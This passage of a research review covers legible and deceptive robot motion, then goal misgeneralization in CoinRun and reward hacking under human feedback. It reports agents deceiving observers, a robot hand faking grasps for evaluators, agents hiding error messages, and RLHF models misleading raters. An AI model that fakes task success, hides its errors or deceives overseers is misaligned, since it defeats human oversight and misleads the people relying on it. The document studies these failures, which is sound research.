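| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

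Signaling the destination did worse than signaling nothing on every measure in the table, though only the difference in the robot's share was statistically significant. It did worse because the reward for legibility only encouraged the robot to keep driving straight, often toward the person. The hallway's two ends are in opposite directions, so driving straight already made the destination as clear as possible. This motion was perfectly legible in Dragan's sense, but people already knew where the robot was going. Participants said that it "ignored my location" and that they felt "about to bump into the robot each time".

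People sped up and slowed down less with each of the three controllers that signaled a side than with the destination controller or the one without legibility, but they rated only the two adaptive controllers as more competent. The fixed-side robot chose a side at random and kept to it even when the person was already moving to that side, and one participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

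Goyal and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The answers did not differ significantly between the five controllers. This may be partly because the robot only ever went to the other end of the hallway, so people could honestly agree with the statement whichever controller it was using. Asking which side the robot would pass on might have produced different answers.

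The researchers found no difference in the ratings, so they then used the motion recordings to compute the last two measures in the table. For each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the passing as settled once this predicted distance stayed above 0.8 meters. With social momentum, that happened 1.63 seconds before the closest point, when the two were still slightly more than two meters apart. With the destination controller, it happened when they were almost side by side.

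Goyal and colleagues interpret an earlier settlement as a sign that the person worked out the robot's intention sooner. That may be so, but the calculation uses the robot's movement as well as the person's, so the predicted distance goes up when the robot swings aside early, even if the person hasn't noticed anything. With social momentum, the robot swung aside earliest and widest and did a larger share of the avoiding, so some of that method's lead must come from the robot getting out of the way.

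The fixed-side controller helps a little to separate the two explanations. People in the hallway had a convention about which side to pass on, and 69% of all encounters followed it. The figure was 81% with the destination controller but only 51% with the fixed-side controller, because its side was random. The fixed-side controller still settled encounters about a second earlier than the two controllers that signaled no side, so its advantage can't come from choosing the side people expected. But it too moved the robot away from the middle of the hallway. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that signaling and considerate behavior are hard to separate here, and suggest varying them independently in future studies.

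### Passing a robot while distracted

Pedestrians are often on the phone, and Goyal and colleagues model such inattention with a number λ that divides every cost before the observer compares the goals. The larger λ is, the less the observer can infer from any movement. In the two-bottle scene, with λ at 1, the path through (3, 5) gave the green bottle a probability of 0.73 at the halfway point. With λ at 2, the probability would be 0.62, and with a very large λ it would stay near 0.5 whatever the hand did.

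The second study had 45 new participants, who did the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used social momentum, the adaptive-side controller or the one without legibility. The participants from the first study served as the comparison group. The distraction clearly worked, since ratings of mental demand were 8.6 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the first study, and average walking speed was 0.96 meters per second, compared with 1.11.

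Distracted people rated the three controllers much the same, but they walked more smoothly beside the robot with social momentum than beside the one without legibility. The adaptive-side controller fell in between, and its advantage over the one without legibility was not significant. Passings were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest point with social momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds without legibility. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no sign that distraction changed the size of the benefit.

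They suggest that distracted walkers respond to a robot's motion at the edge of their vision without consciously interpreting it, which would explain why the benefit appears in their walking but not in their ratings. However, a robot that gives way early would produce the same pattern even if the walker noticed nothing. The timing supports this second explanation. With all three controllers, distracted people settled their passings earlier than attentive people had in the first study, and their slower walking accounts for only part of the difference. If the measure mainly reflected how soon people understood the robot, distracted people should have settled their passings later. The robot also changed speed more abruptly around distracted people, so it was probably doing more of the adjusting.

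The robot never went faster than 0.33 meters per second, about a third of walking pace, and it met one person at a time, so participants did not need to watch it closely. When participants were distracted, social momentum had a larger advantage for those who walked faster. This suggests that the choice of controller might matter more with a faster robot, but the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and have not tested it separately.

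### Robots in public places

Researchers have also watched commercial robots in airports and on city streets, among people who were not recruited for a study. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analyzed six hours of video of two cleaning robots in a large European airport. In one scene, a robot stopped directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child, and all four people stopped too. A few seconds later, just as they started to walk around it, the robot drove off into the path of the mother, who had to pull her child along to get past.

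The people in this scene needed to know whether the robot had stopped to let them through, not which part of the floor it would clean next. This fits the hallway result, where knowing how the robot would pass helped more than knowing where it was going. But a motionless robot looks the same whatever its reason for stopping. Brown and colleagues describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, which sometimes seem to be waiting for another car and then set off just as it does. The researchers chose their clips to illustrate such difficulties, so the videos don't show how common these are.

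On pavements, people mostly give way to delivery robots. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed delivery robots through two English towns and recorded about 12 hours of video. Some passers-by waved at the robots, and one pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot that was trying to cross. Most made room for the robots while paying them hardly any attention. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul for a week each and found that the robots rarely moved aside for anyone. The robots sounded a car horn or played the polite request in the title, and people cleared the path. In the busier district, where pedestrians hurried along looking straight ahead or talking on the phone, few noticed a knee-high robot until the last moment, and near-collisions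 were frequent.

A robot's smooth passage through a crowd is weak evidence that its motion is legible, because people can accommodate the robot without knowing what it is about to do. An exaggerated swing in its path, meant to show where it is going, would also do little for a pedestrian who never looks down.

With automated vehicles, too, what the vehicle does seems to matter more than any added signal. In the pedestrian experiment *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants said that the vehicle's yielding, speed and distance influenced their decision to cross more than any of its explicit cues. Whether they crossed in front of the vehicle or behind it also depended mainly on whether it yielded, and hardly at all on which of five exteriors it had. However, the experiment only compared yielding with not yielding, so it did not test whether a legible way of yielding works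 better than an ordinary one.

None of the field studies compares legible motion with any other kind, so the evidence that it helps people comes from laboratories. Goyal and colleagues are preparing to run their hallway robot in a university building, among people on their way elsewhere.

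## Experiments in which the same methods conceal the goal

In most of the experiments so far, legible motion pointed to the object the robot was going to reach, because the researchers entered the robot's actual goal in the legibility score. The score rises with an observer's belief in whichever goal is entered, regardless of where the hand ends up.

In *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa replaced the real goal with a decoy in the legibility score but kept the real goal as the end of the path and left the rest of the method unchanged. With only two goals, maximizing the probability of the decoy is the same as minimizing the probability of the real goal. Yammanuru and colleagues use a score for illegible motion that equals 1 minus the legibility score. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats revealing a goal and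 hiding it as opposite versions of one planning problem.

Dragan and colleagues mention military uses but are more interested in other applications. A robot that can feint is a more engaging opponent in games or sports, and a rehabilitation robot might trick patients into pushing harder. A robot that can compute misleading motion can also measure how misleading its ordinary motion is, and so avoid deceiving people by accident.

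### What imitation costs

Suppose the robot in the bottle scene is heading for the red bottle on the left, but its designer wants the woman at the table to expect the green one. The robot can copy the honest robot's path through (3, 5). At that point the model observer wrongly favors green, with the same probability of 0.73 as for the honest robot. The deceptive robot then has to come back across the table to reach the red bottle, so it travels 12.2 units, while the honest robot travels 11.2.

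The difference is 1.02 units, the same as the observer's log-odds in favor of green. The two must match because both robots have traveled equally far when they reach (3, 5), so their totals differ only in the remaining distance. If the bottles are equally far from the start and equally probable beforehand, the observer's log-odds also depend only on that difference.

| Halfway point | Honest robot's path | Pretender's path | Pretender's extra cost | Probability of green there |
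|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 5) | 10.05 | 10.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| (3, 5) | 11.22 | 12.23 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| (6, 5) | 14.88 | 16.41 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| (20, 5) | 40.26 | 42.20 | 1.94 | 0.87 |

Readable motion is therefore evidence of the robot's goal only to the extent that imitating it takes a pretender extra effort. Most of the distance the honest robot adds by exaggerating doesn't strengthen that evidence, because the pretender travels it too. Swinging out to (20, 5) adds 30 units to the honest robot's path but makes the pretender's path only 1.94 units longer than the honest one. The difference can never exceed 2 units, since a pretender could follow the honest robot all the way to the green bottle and then cross the two units to the red one. Dragan and colleagues note the same symmetry in passing: with two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy deception takes.

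Biologists have long argued about a similar question. According to the Handicap Principle, signals such as the peacock's train are honest because they are a burden to produce. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose between two signals, and a receiver who saw only the signal decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. The signals' reliability depended much less on what honest senders paid than on how the costs differed between the two kinds of sender. In the conditions meant to keep signals honest, the stronger signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints more than the weaker one and low-quality senders 1,500 more, so low-quality senders would have lost money by cheating even if they won the prize. Honesty was very high in these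 conditions even when honest senders earned money by signaling. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reach the same conclusion with a mathematical model.

In the bottle scene, too, an honest robot could signal its goal without traveling any extra distance. When the bottles stood ten units apart, the straight path gave green a probability of 0.97 at the halfway point. A robot that had only pretended to head for green up to that point would have had to travel 3.4 units more than the honest one.

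All of this measures cost as the observer sees it. A pretender may not mind the detour, or may gain more from the deception than it loses by the detour. Costs can also change with practice. *Practice reduces the costs of producing head fakes in basketball* reports that looking one way and passing the other worsens the faking player's own performance, and that practice reduces this effect.

An observer who suspects deception should therefore ask how often robots heading for the red bottle imitate robots heading for the green one. Suppose every robot heading for green goes through (3, 5). If one in ten robots heading for red also does, a robot at that point is heading for green with probability 0.91. If half of them do, the probability is 0.67, and if all of them do, it is 0.5 and she learns nothing from the path. Planning researchers call a planner secure when it produces the same visible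 behavior whichever goal it receives. As Chakraborti and colleagues explain, even an adversary who reruns such a planner can't work out the real goal.

A robot can also imitate another goal without compromising its own when nobody intends to deceive. The hand that learned to grasp whichever bottle is on the right moves just as it would under the intended goal until someone swaps the bottles, so the log-odds between the two goals stay at zero until then.

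### How people deceive, and whether it works

Dragan and colleagues first asked six people and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, in 11 layouts. Everyone agreed that the normal path was a straight line. In 67% of the deceptive paths for the main layouts, the six people exaggerated the dot's movement toward the wrong goal. In another 7% the dot went to the wrong goal and then the right one, in 14% it alternated between the two, and in about 5% it stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. The animator also preferred a path that indicated the wrong goal, because viewers would believe it for longer and with more confidence. When six other people reached for real objects, three exaggerated their movement toward the wrong one.

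The researchers then tested the paths online with 234 people, who each saw one clip of the dot, cut off near the beginning, in the middle or near the end, and guessed where it was going. The path from the formula, the animator's path and a path by one of the six amateurs all misled people significantly more than a straight line did. The amateur's path, which hovered around the wrong goal, was the most deceptive of the three near the end. By then, 65% of the people who saw the formula's path guessed correctly, because the formula produces smooth curves that start turning toward the real goal early.

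In a comparison of three deceptive strategies with 313 people, exaggeration misled the most, as the model predicted, followed by ambiguity and then alternation. The ambiguous path misled people more than predicted. The dot went straight up the middle, so the model observer would have stayed at 50%, but a surprising number of people were sure that it was "clearly" heading for one side.

The method also worked with a robot arm, which 120 people watched on video. Those it misled reasoned much as the principle of rational action would suggest, explaining that the first movement to the left would have been inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. Once the arm turned toward its real goal, some of them found reasons to keep their first answer, such as that the robot was only adjusting the angle of its hand. Deceptive motion can therefore mislead observers whose reasoning is sound,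 because it relies on the same assumption of efficiency that makes legible motion work.

### What deception does to trust

In the only live experiment in the series, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would grab, then take that bottle before the robot did. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds, once to each bottle, and deceptively in the third round.

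Afterwards, the players rated the robot as a better adversary (p < 0.001) and trusted it less (p < 0.01). They also found it more engaging, but this result is not significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. The researchers' closing discussion lists intelligence among the ratings that rose significantly, but their own analysis found no significant increase (p = 0.11). No comparison group played a third honest round, so some of the change may come from losing the bottle rather than from being deceived. However, the players' comments support the researchers' interpretation. Several said that the robot had kept to the rules but that they now knew it could trick them. One player's trust did not fall, because the robot had broken no rule.

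Only seven of the 12 thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, which is fairly close to the truth, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm, which "had to stretch". In the tea experiment, by contrast, people felt tricked by a planner that had no model of an observer. People can evidently miss intentional deception and also see it where there is none.

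### Informing one observer and misleading another

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) shows how a planner can reveal its goal to a friendly observer while hiding it from an adversary. The two observers must perceive or know different things, because otherwise any plan would reveal the same amount to both. In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, and the friendly observer can look up which factory each loaded package came from. If the truck loads both packages from the same factory, she knows exactly which two it is delivering. The adversary can't tell the packages apart and still has to consider all six possible pairs.

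In February 2026, Yammanuru and colleagues applied this idea to paths. Their planner, which scores only the stretch of path each observer can see, also gives every observer a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight rewards legibility to that observer and a negative one rewards illegibility. They tested it on simulated observers, with these legibility scores:

| What the observers can see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
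|---|---|---|---|
| Their views partly overlap; equal weights | Straight | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| | Planned, with a decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Planned, avoiding the hostile view | 0.54 | 0 |
| Friendly view inside hostile view; friend has four times the weight | Straight | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| | Planned, with a decoy | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Hostile view inside friendly view; adversary has four times the weight | Straight | 0.44 | 0.43 |
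| | Planned, with a decoy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The planner did well when it could keep the robot out of the adversary's sight. When one observer's view lay inside the other's, both ended up with almost the same score, because they saw much the same motion and drew the same conclusions, so misleading the adversary also misled the friend. In the case where the friend mattered more, the straight line would have been the better choice. Adding up the weighted scores as the researchers define their objective gives 0.57 for the straight line and 0.54 for the planned path.

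These results also depend on the robot knowing where each observer is looking and whose side she is on. No people took part, and Yammanuru and colleagues point out that real observers, human or machine, might learn to recognize a deception if the robot repeats it.

### When observers learn to discount the signal

One of the people who reached for real objects had raised a similar objection, that an exaggerated movement in a game would make the opponent suspicious. If there are only two bottles, someone who knows that the robot always feints can pick the one it doesn't seem to be reaching for.

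Dragan and colleagues tested repeated deception on 51 people. Each person watched the dot in six scenes, guessed its goal halfway through each scene, and then saw where it went. For one group the dot always exaggerated toward the wrong goal, and for another it always stayed ambiguous. For the third group it exaggerated toward the wrong goal in the first scene and then mixed deceptive and legible paths at random, which is in theory the best strategy against an observer who can choose whether to believe the dot.

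In the first scene, the exaggerated path fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth scene, exaggeration fooled significantly fewer people than ambiguity did. Over all six scenes, the mixture produced the most wrong answers. This was partly luck, because the random draw contained four deceptive scenes and two honest ones, so always trusting the dot gave the wrong answer two-thirds of the time.

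Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, extended the test to 20 rounds with 60 people, who moved a slider toward the target they expected a simulated robot to reach. For half of them, a program varied the robot's behavior to avoid repetition and sometimes sent it straight to its goal. Their average error, on a scale from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong), was 0.57 in the first round and between 0.47 and 0.54 in the rest. The other half saw behaviors chosen at random, and their errors fell in the later rounds.

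People would get an error of 0.5 by leaving the slider in the middle, so the varied program kept them uncertain but did not keep them believing in the wrong target. An observer can always ignore a signal that has misled her, so repeated deception can make motion uninformative but can't easily sustain a false belief. It also damages trust. After 20 rounds, people rated the robot 2.2 out of 7 for trust, although they rated it 6.1 for entertainment.

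Machine observers also adapt. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that fixed ways of concealing a goal stop working once the observer learns from past episodes.

People can adjust to individual deceivers. Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues (2024), in *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*, showed 34 students photographs of three players who looked the wrong way in 20%, 50% or 80% of their passes. The students knew these rates and pressed a key to indicate the direction of each pass. They took 349 milliseconds to respond to a fake by the player who rarely faked, and 332 to respond to an honest pass by the same player. Averaged over all three players, the difference between fakes and honest passes disappeared. Much of this adjustment seems to come from memory rather than strategy, as seeing a turned head brings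 back the response that went with it last time.

Observers in these experiments could adjust because they learned after each guess where the dot, robot or ball had actually gone. If the robot had always stopped halfway, they would have had no reason to doubt the feint.

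## What readable behavior shows about a goal that was learned in training

People learned to discount a feint because they eventually saw where the dot had gone. With a trained agent, observers may learn nothing about the goal even from seeing how the movement ends. The hand that learned to grasp whichever bottle is on the right finishes every training session holding the green one, because the green bottle is always on the right in training. An observer who believes the hand learned the intended goal would expect the same result.

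Designers might try to make such an agent's goal visible by rewarding it for legibility during training. The simplest way is to add a bonus:

training reward = reward for the task + β × P(intended goal | behavior)

The observer assigns the probability, and β sets its weight. Designers can enter a planner's actual goal, but for a trained agent they can enter only the goal they want it to have, because they don't know which one it has learned.

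The bonus therefore depends on what the observer believes, not on the learned goal. Both parts of the reward depend on what the agent does in training, not on what it would do in situations that training leaves out. Two agents that behave alike in training earn the same reward, even if one has learned the intended goal and the other has learned a different goal that calls for the same behavior. Raising β doesn't change this, because both agents get the same bonus.

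The observer can't tell the two agents apart either, because behavior that is equally probable under both goals leaves the odds between them unchanged. An agent with the wrong goal can therefore act like one with the right goal without compromising its own.

### Coins at the right-hand end

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the screen image, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. A program generated levels with varied terrain but always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

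Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.9 to the goal "get the coin" and 0.1 to "go right". An agent with either goal runs to the right-hand end of each level, so these probabilities stay the same whether she watches one level or 100,000.

Expressive motion doesn't change this. If the designers add a bonus for a high leap at the coin, agents with either goal learn to leap, because an agent that leaps whenever it nears the right-hand wall earns the same bonus. An observer who knows how the agents were trained would stay at 0.9. One who doesn't might think such a leap four times as likely from an agent that is after the coin. That would raise her odds to 36 to 1 and her probability to 0.97 after a single level, but she wouldn't be right any more often.

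Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places in the level. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the training. Confidence of 0.9 that the agents' goal was "get the coin" would have been badly misplaced, and no number of training levels would have corrected it.

A later replication in *CoinRun* shows how easily collecting the coin can be mistaken for pursuing it. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of 50,000 new ones, but a program that only cycled through three ways of moving right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. The agent's slightly higher rate may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues also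 found that their agents missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so a weak attraction to the coin may have existed alongside the much stronger tendency to go right.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it in new levels. Shah and colleagues got a similar result in their own version by spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. Both changes add levels in which "get the coin" and "go right" require different actions.

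The proprietary method in *CoinRun* instead asks a person which goal was intended. The agent explores 50 levels in which the coin has been moved, without any reward, and the method produces two candidate goals that fit the original training. A person sees one typical image for each goal and picks the right one. After further training on the goal she chose, the agent collected the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 65% for an agent that pursued both candidates equally without her answer. More levels where the two goals agree would not have shown which one was intended.

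### When readable behavior does reveal the goal

Readable behavior is good evidence of a goal if the agent would have behaved differently with another goal. This is true of a planner, whose designer can change the goal from the green bottle to the red one and watch the path change. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes the same setup for a whole policy, in which the agent's reward at each step is the probability that a person would assign to its objective after seeing its current state and action. The designers specify the objective, and if the planner solves the problem exactly, the policy is the best one for that objective in every state of the model, including those that nobody watches.

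Training on many goals can make a learned policy depend on its goal in a similar way. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, draw a new goal at random for each episode and give it to the agent as an input. A second agent doesn't receive the goal and has to infer it from what the first one does. The first agent trains alone, without any model of its observer, to maximize

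reward for the task + β × information that its actions carry about the goal

The information term compares what the agent does in a given place under its current goal with what it does there on average over all goals. Suppose an agent reaches a junction with two equally likely goals, one to the left and one to the right. If it always turns toward its goal, it reveals one bit of information, the most possible in this case. If it turns the right way 90% of the time, it reveals 0.53 bits, and if it turns at random, it reveals none. A positive β trains the agent to reveal its goal, and a negative β trains it to hide the goal. In two simple games, the second agent earned more reward when the first had trained with a positive β, and less when β was negative.

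An agent that went right in every episode would earn no information bonus, so this kind of training would penalize the behavior seen in CoinRun. Strouse and colleagues hope the training will also help people understand agents whose reward doesn't match what their designers wanted.

That hope is only partly justified, because the bonus measures information about the label the agent receives. Suppose the labels are "green" and "red", and the green bottle is on the right in every session. The hand can learn to reach right for "green" and left for "red". Its motion then carries the full bit, and an observer guesses the label correctly every time, but if someone swaps the bottles, the hand picks up the wrong one under both labels. Varying the goal shows that the agent responds to the label, but an observer can't tell whether the agent has learned to link the label to a color or to a side unless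 the positions of the bottles vary too.

*Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) uses a related bonus to reveal an agent's state rather than its goal. An estimator tries to infer the state from the agent's actions alone, and its accuracy counts toward the agent's reward. The estimator did significantly better with this policy than with one trained without the bonus. The designers could compare each estimate with the agent's actual state, but they have no equivalent record of a learned goal. If they compare estimates with the intended goal instead, they assume that the agent learned that goal, which is what they are trying to find out.

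Legible motion might still expose a different goal because it favors one goal from the start, and an agent with another goal usually has to go out of its way to imitate that. If the coin were on a high ledge halfway through the level, an agent whose only goal was to go right would lose time by climbing to it. If the agent ran past, it would miss the reward, and training would change its behavior. But when the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin and one that only goes right can both run toward it early without a detour, so early commitment doesn't distinguish them.

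A detour that takes extra time is also weaker evidence of an agent's goal if the agent stands to gain from making it. Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly capable system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators to serve that goal. Such a system could fetch every coin on a ledge for as long as it expected to gain more from the observer's trust than it lost in time. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agents did this, as they had just never been trained on a level where going right was a mistake.

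### Goals nobody listed and surprises that never come

The catch-all hypothesis M0 also doesn't help an observer who has never considered that the agent's goal might be "go right", because running right in CoinRun fits "get the coin" perfectly.

During training, the coin always lay beside a wall, so agents that ran past a moved coin could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through it, which supports "go right".

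The training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and neither had learned the intended goal. Someone watching ordinary levels would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

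Explicability creates a different problem. An agent rewarded for it avoids actions that would surprise the observer, and a surprise may be her first clue that the agent's goal is wrong. Suppose that an agent with the intended goal does something odd in 1% of levels, perhaps through clumsiness, and an agent with the wrong goal does so in 10%. If an observer starts with a probability of 0.9 that the agent has the intended goal and sees 20 levels without anything odd, she can reasonably raise it to 0.98. Now suppose that designers penalize odd behavior until both kinds of agent show it in only 1% of the levels she watches. Twenty uneventful levels are then no evidence for either goal, so her probability should stay at 0.9, and she will be overconfident if she still raises it to 0.98.

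Removing the surprises would also remove the wrong goal in some circumstances, because an agent that did the right thing in every situation would have the intended goal by definition. But the observer would need to have correct expectations and see every relevant kind of situation. Otherwise, the penalty for surprising her may change the agent only in the situations she sees.

Sreedharan and colleagues recognized a version of this problem in planners. A robot needs explicable plans mainly when its own model is not among those the observer considers, since otherwise its best plan would already make sense to her. By doing what she expects, it reinforces a false belief. They suggest that such plans are white lies, meant to make the interaction easier rather than to do harm. They also describe a milder form, in which the robot only chooses among plans that are already optimal for it. They call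 this a lie by omission, because the robot leaves her mistaken belief in place without doing anything extra to support it. In both cases, the observer cannot tell from the behavior alone that her conclusion is false.

The harm from an owner's false belief about a robot depends on what the belief is about. Little harm is done if the robot takes the route she expects and she never learns that its elbow is stiff. But if she is wrong about its goal, she may give it a task it should not have.

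When a planner has a recorded goal, explanation can avoid the problem. The robot keeps its own plan, so the observer still sees the surprising action and then hears a reason for it. If the explanation comes from the model the robot plans with, it can reveal that someone entered the wrong goal.

However, an explanation only has to correct the observer's model enough to make the agent's plan the best one in it. In an ordinary CoinRun level, running right is already the best plan for an agent that wants the coin, so the agent doesn't have to explain anything, and the observer stays wrong about its goal. A trained agent also lacks the list of statements that a planner uses to build explanations. Designers could train it to produce explanations, but if they rewarded the ones that satisfied the observer, they would again be rewarding the agent for what she believes.

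### What happens when designers train for approval

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. When the reward comes from people's judgments, it can also be wrong, because people may approve of something that only looks right.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with DeepMind in which a person repeatedly compared two short clips of a simulated agent and chose the one that looked closer to the desired behavior. An algorithm inferred a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. This worked well for some tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

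In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. From that angle, the evaluators could hardly tell this from a real grasp, so they approved both. The researchers solved the problem without changing the method, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. This is only one example, and it concerns whether the robot did the task rather than which goal it would pursue elsewhere, but it shows that a reward based on appearances can teach a robot to look as if it is doing a task when it isn't.

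*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this kind of situation mathematically. In one example, an agent is supposed to install software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose, for example, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the installation 0. The rating of a silent log depends on how likely the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is.

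| What the agent does | True average value | Average rating if she puts a hidden failure at 0.1 | Average rating if she puts it at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

If she is trusting, hiding errors gets by far the best rating, so training on her ratings will produce an agent that hides them. With these numbers, leaving errors visible would get a better rating only if she put the probability of a hidden failure above 0.8. In Lang and colleagues' own simulated version, the trained agent switched from one behavior to the other exactly where the theory predicted.

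Training can also go wrong when the evaluator is too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so such an evaluator trains the agent to fill the log with details she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each situation always looks the same to the evaluator, there are two basic ways for such training to go wrong. Compared with a truly optimal agent that she rates lower, an agent that is optimal only by her ratings must either lead her to overestimate its results more or sacrifice real results so that she underestimates them less.

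Designers who know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes can correct for some of this. In four small test cases where ordinary training failed, a corrected version found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In some cases, even unlimited feedback can't determine what the user wants. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off the error messages, so no comparison can show how much the user would mind having them off. As in CoinRun, more data of the same kind doesn't help.

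Researchers disagree about whether this happens with real evaluators and ordinary training methods. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for training on people's judgments. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for those judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings. In the other task, the model wrote short programs and was rewarded based on whether they passed the two easiest tests. Human evaluators then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

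| Task and source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence, and faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved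 and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model was never given the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue better but can hardly learn to answer correctly.

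Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer language model and a prompt that made it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original study. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Lack of information therefore seems to explain most of why accuracy did not improve in the original, but not the whole difference between the two studies. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

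The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF makes people accept more wrong answers, though people did accept more of them from these particular models after training. The size of the increases is a poor guide to what other training would do. Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. On that reading, the two studies fit the theory fairly well, because training improved accuracy when the reward could depend on the truth and improved appearances when it couldn't.

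Text can also be readable without being reliable. An answer full of citations looks well sourced, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking the citations reveals whether it is, and that checking is laborious and rating schemes tend to skip it. Examining a model's internal activity may not solve this problem. Wen and colleagues tried a type of detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, such a result would mean that the detector failed to carry over to a new task, not that the model contains no sign of fabrication.

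### The missing experiment

These studies of approval all measure how well a model did its task, not which goal it would pursue in a new kind of situation. To test whether a reward for legibility affects the learned goal, researchers would have to train agents with and without the reward, then compare their behavior in situations where the possible goals conflict. A search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026.

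The closest work tests whether an observer can identify something the researchers already know. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* specifies the objective in advance, and *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* deals with the agent's states. Persiani and Hellström, whose agents learned to avoid cells of other colors, equate an agent's intention with its policy. This definition is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves no separate goal that the policy could misrepresent.

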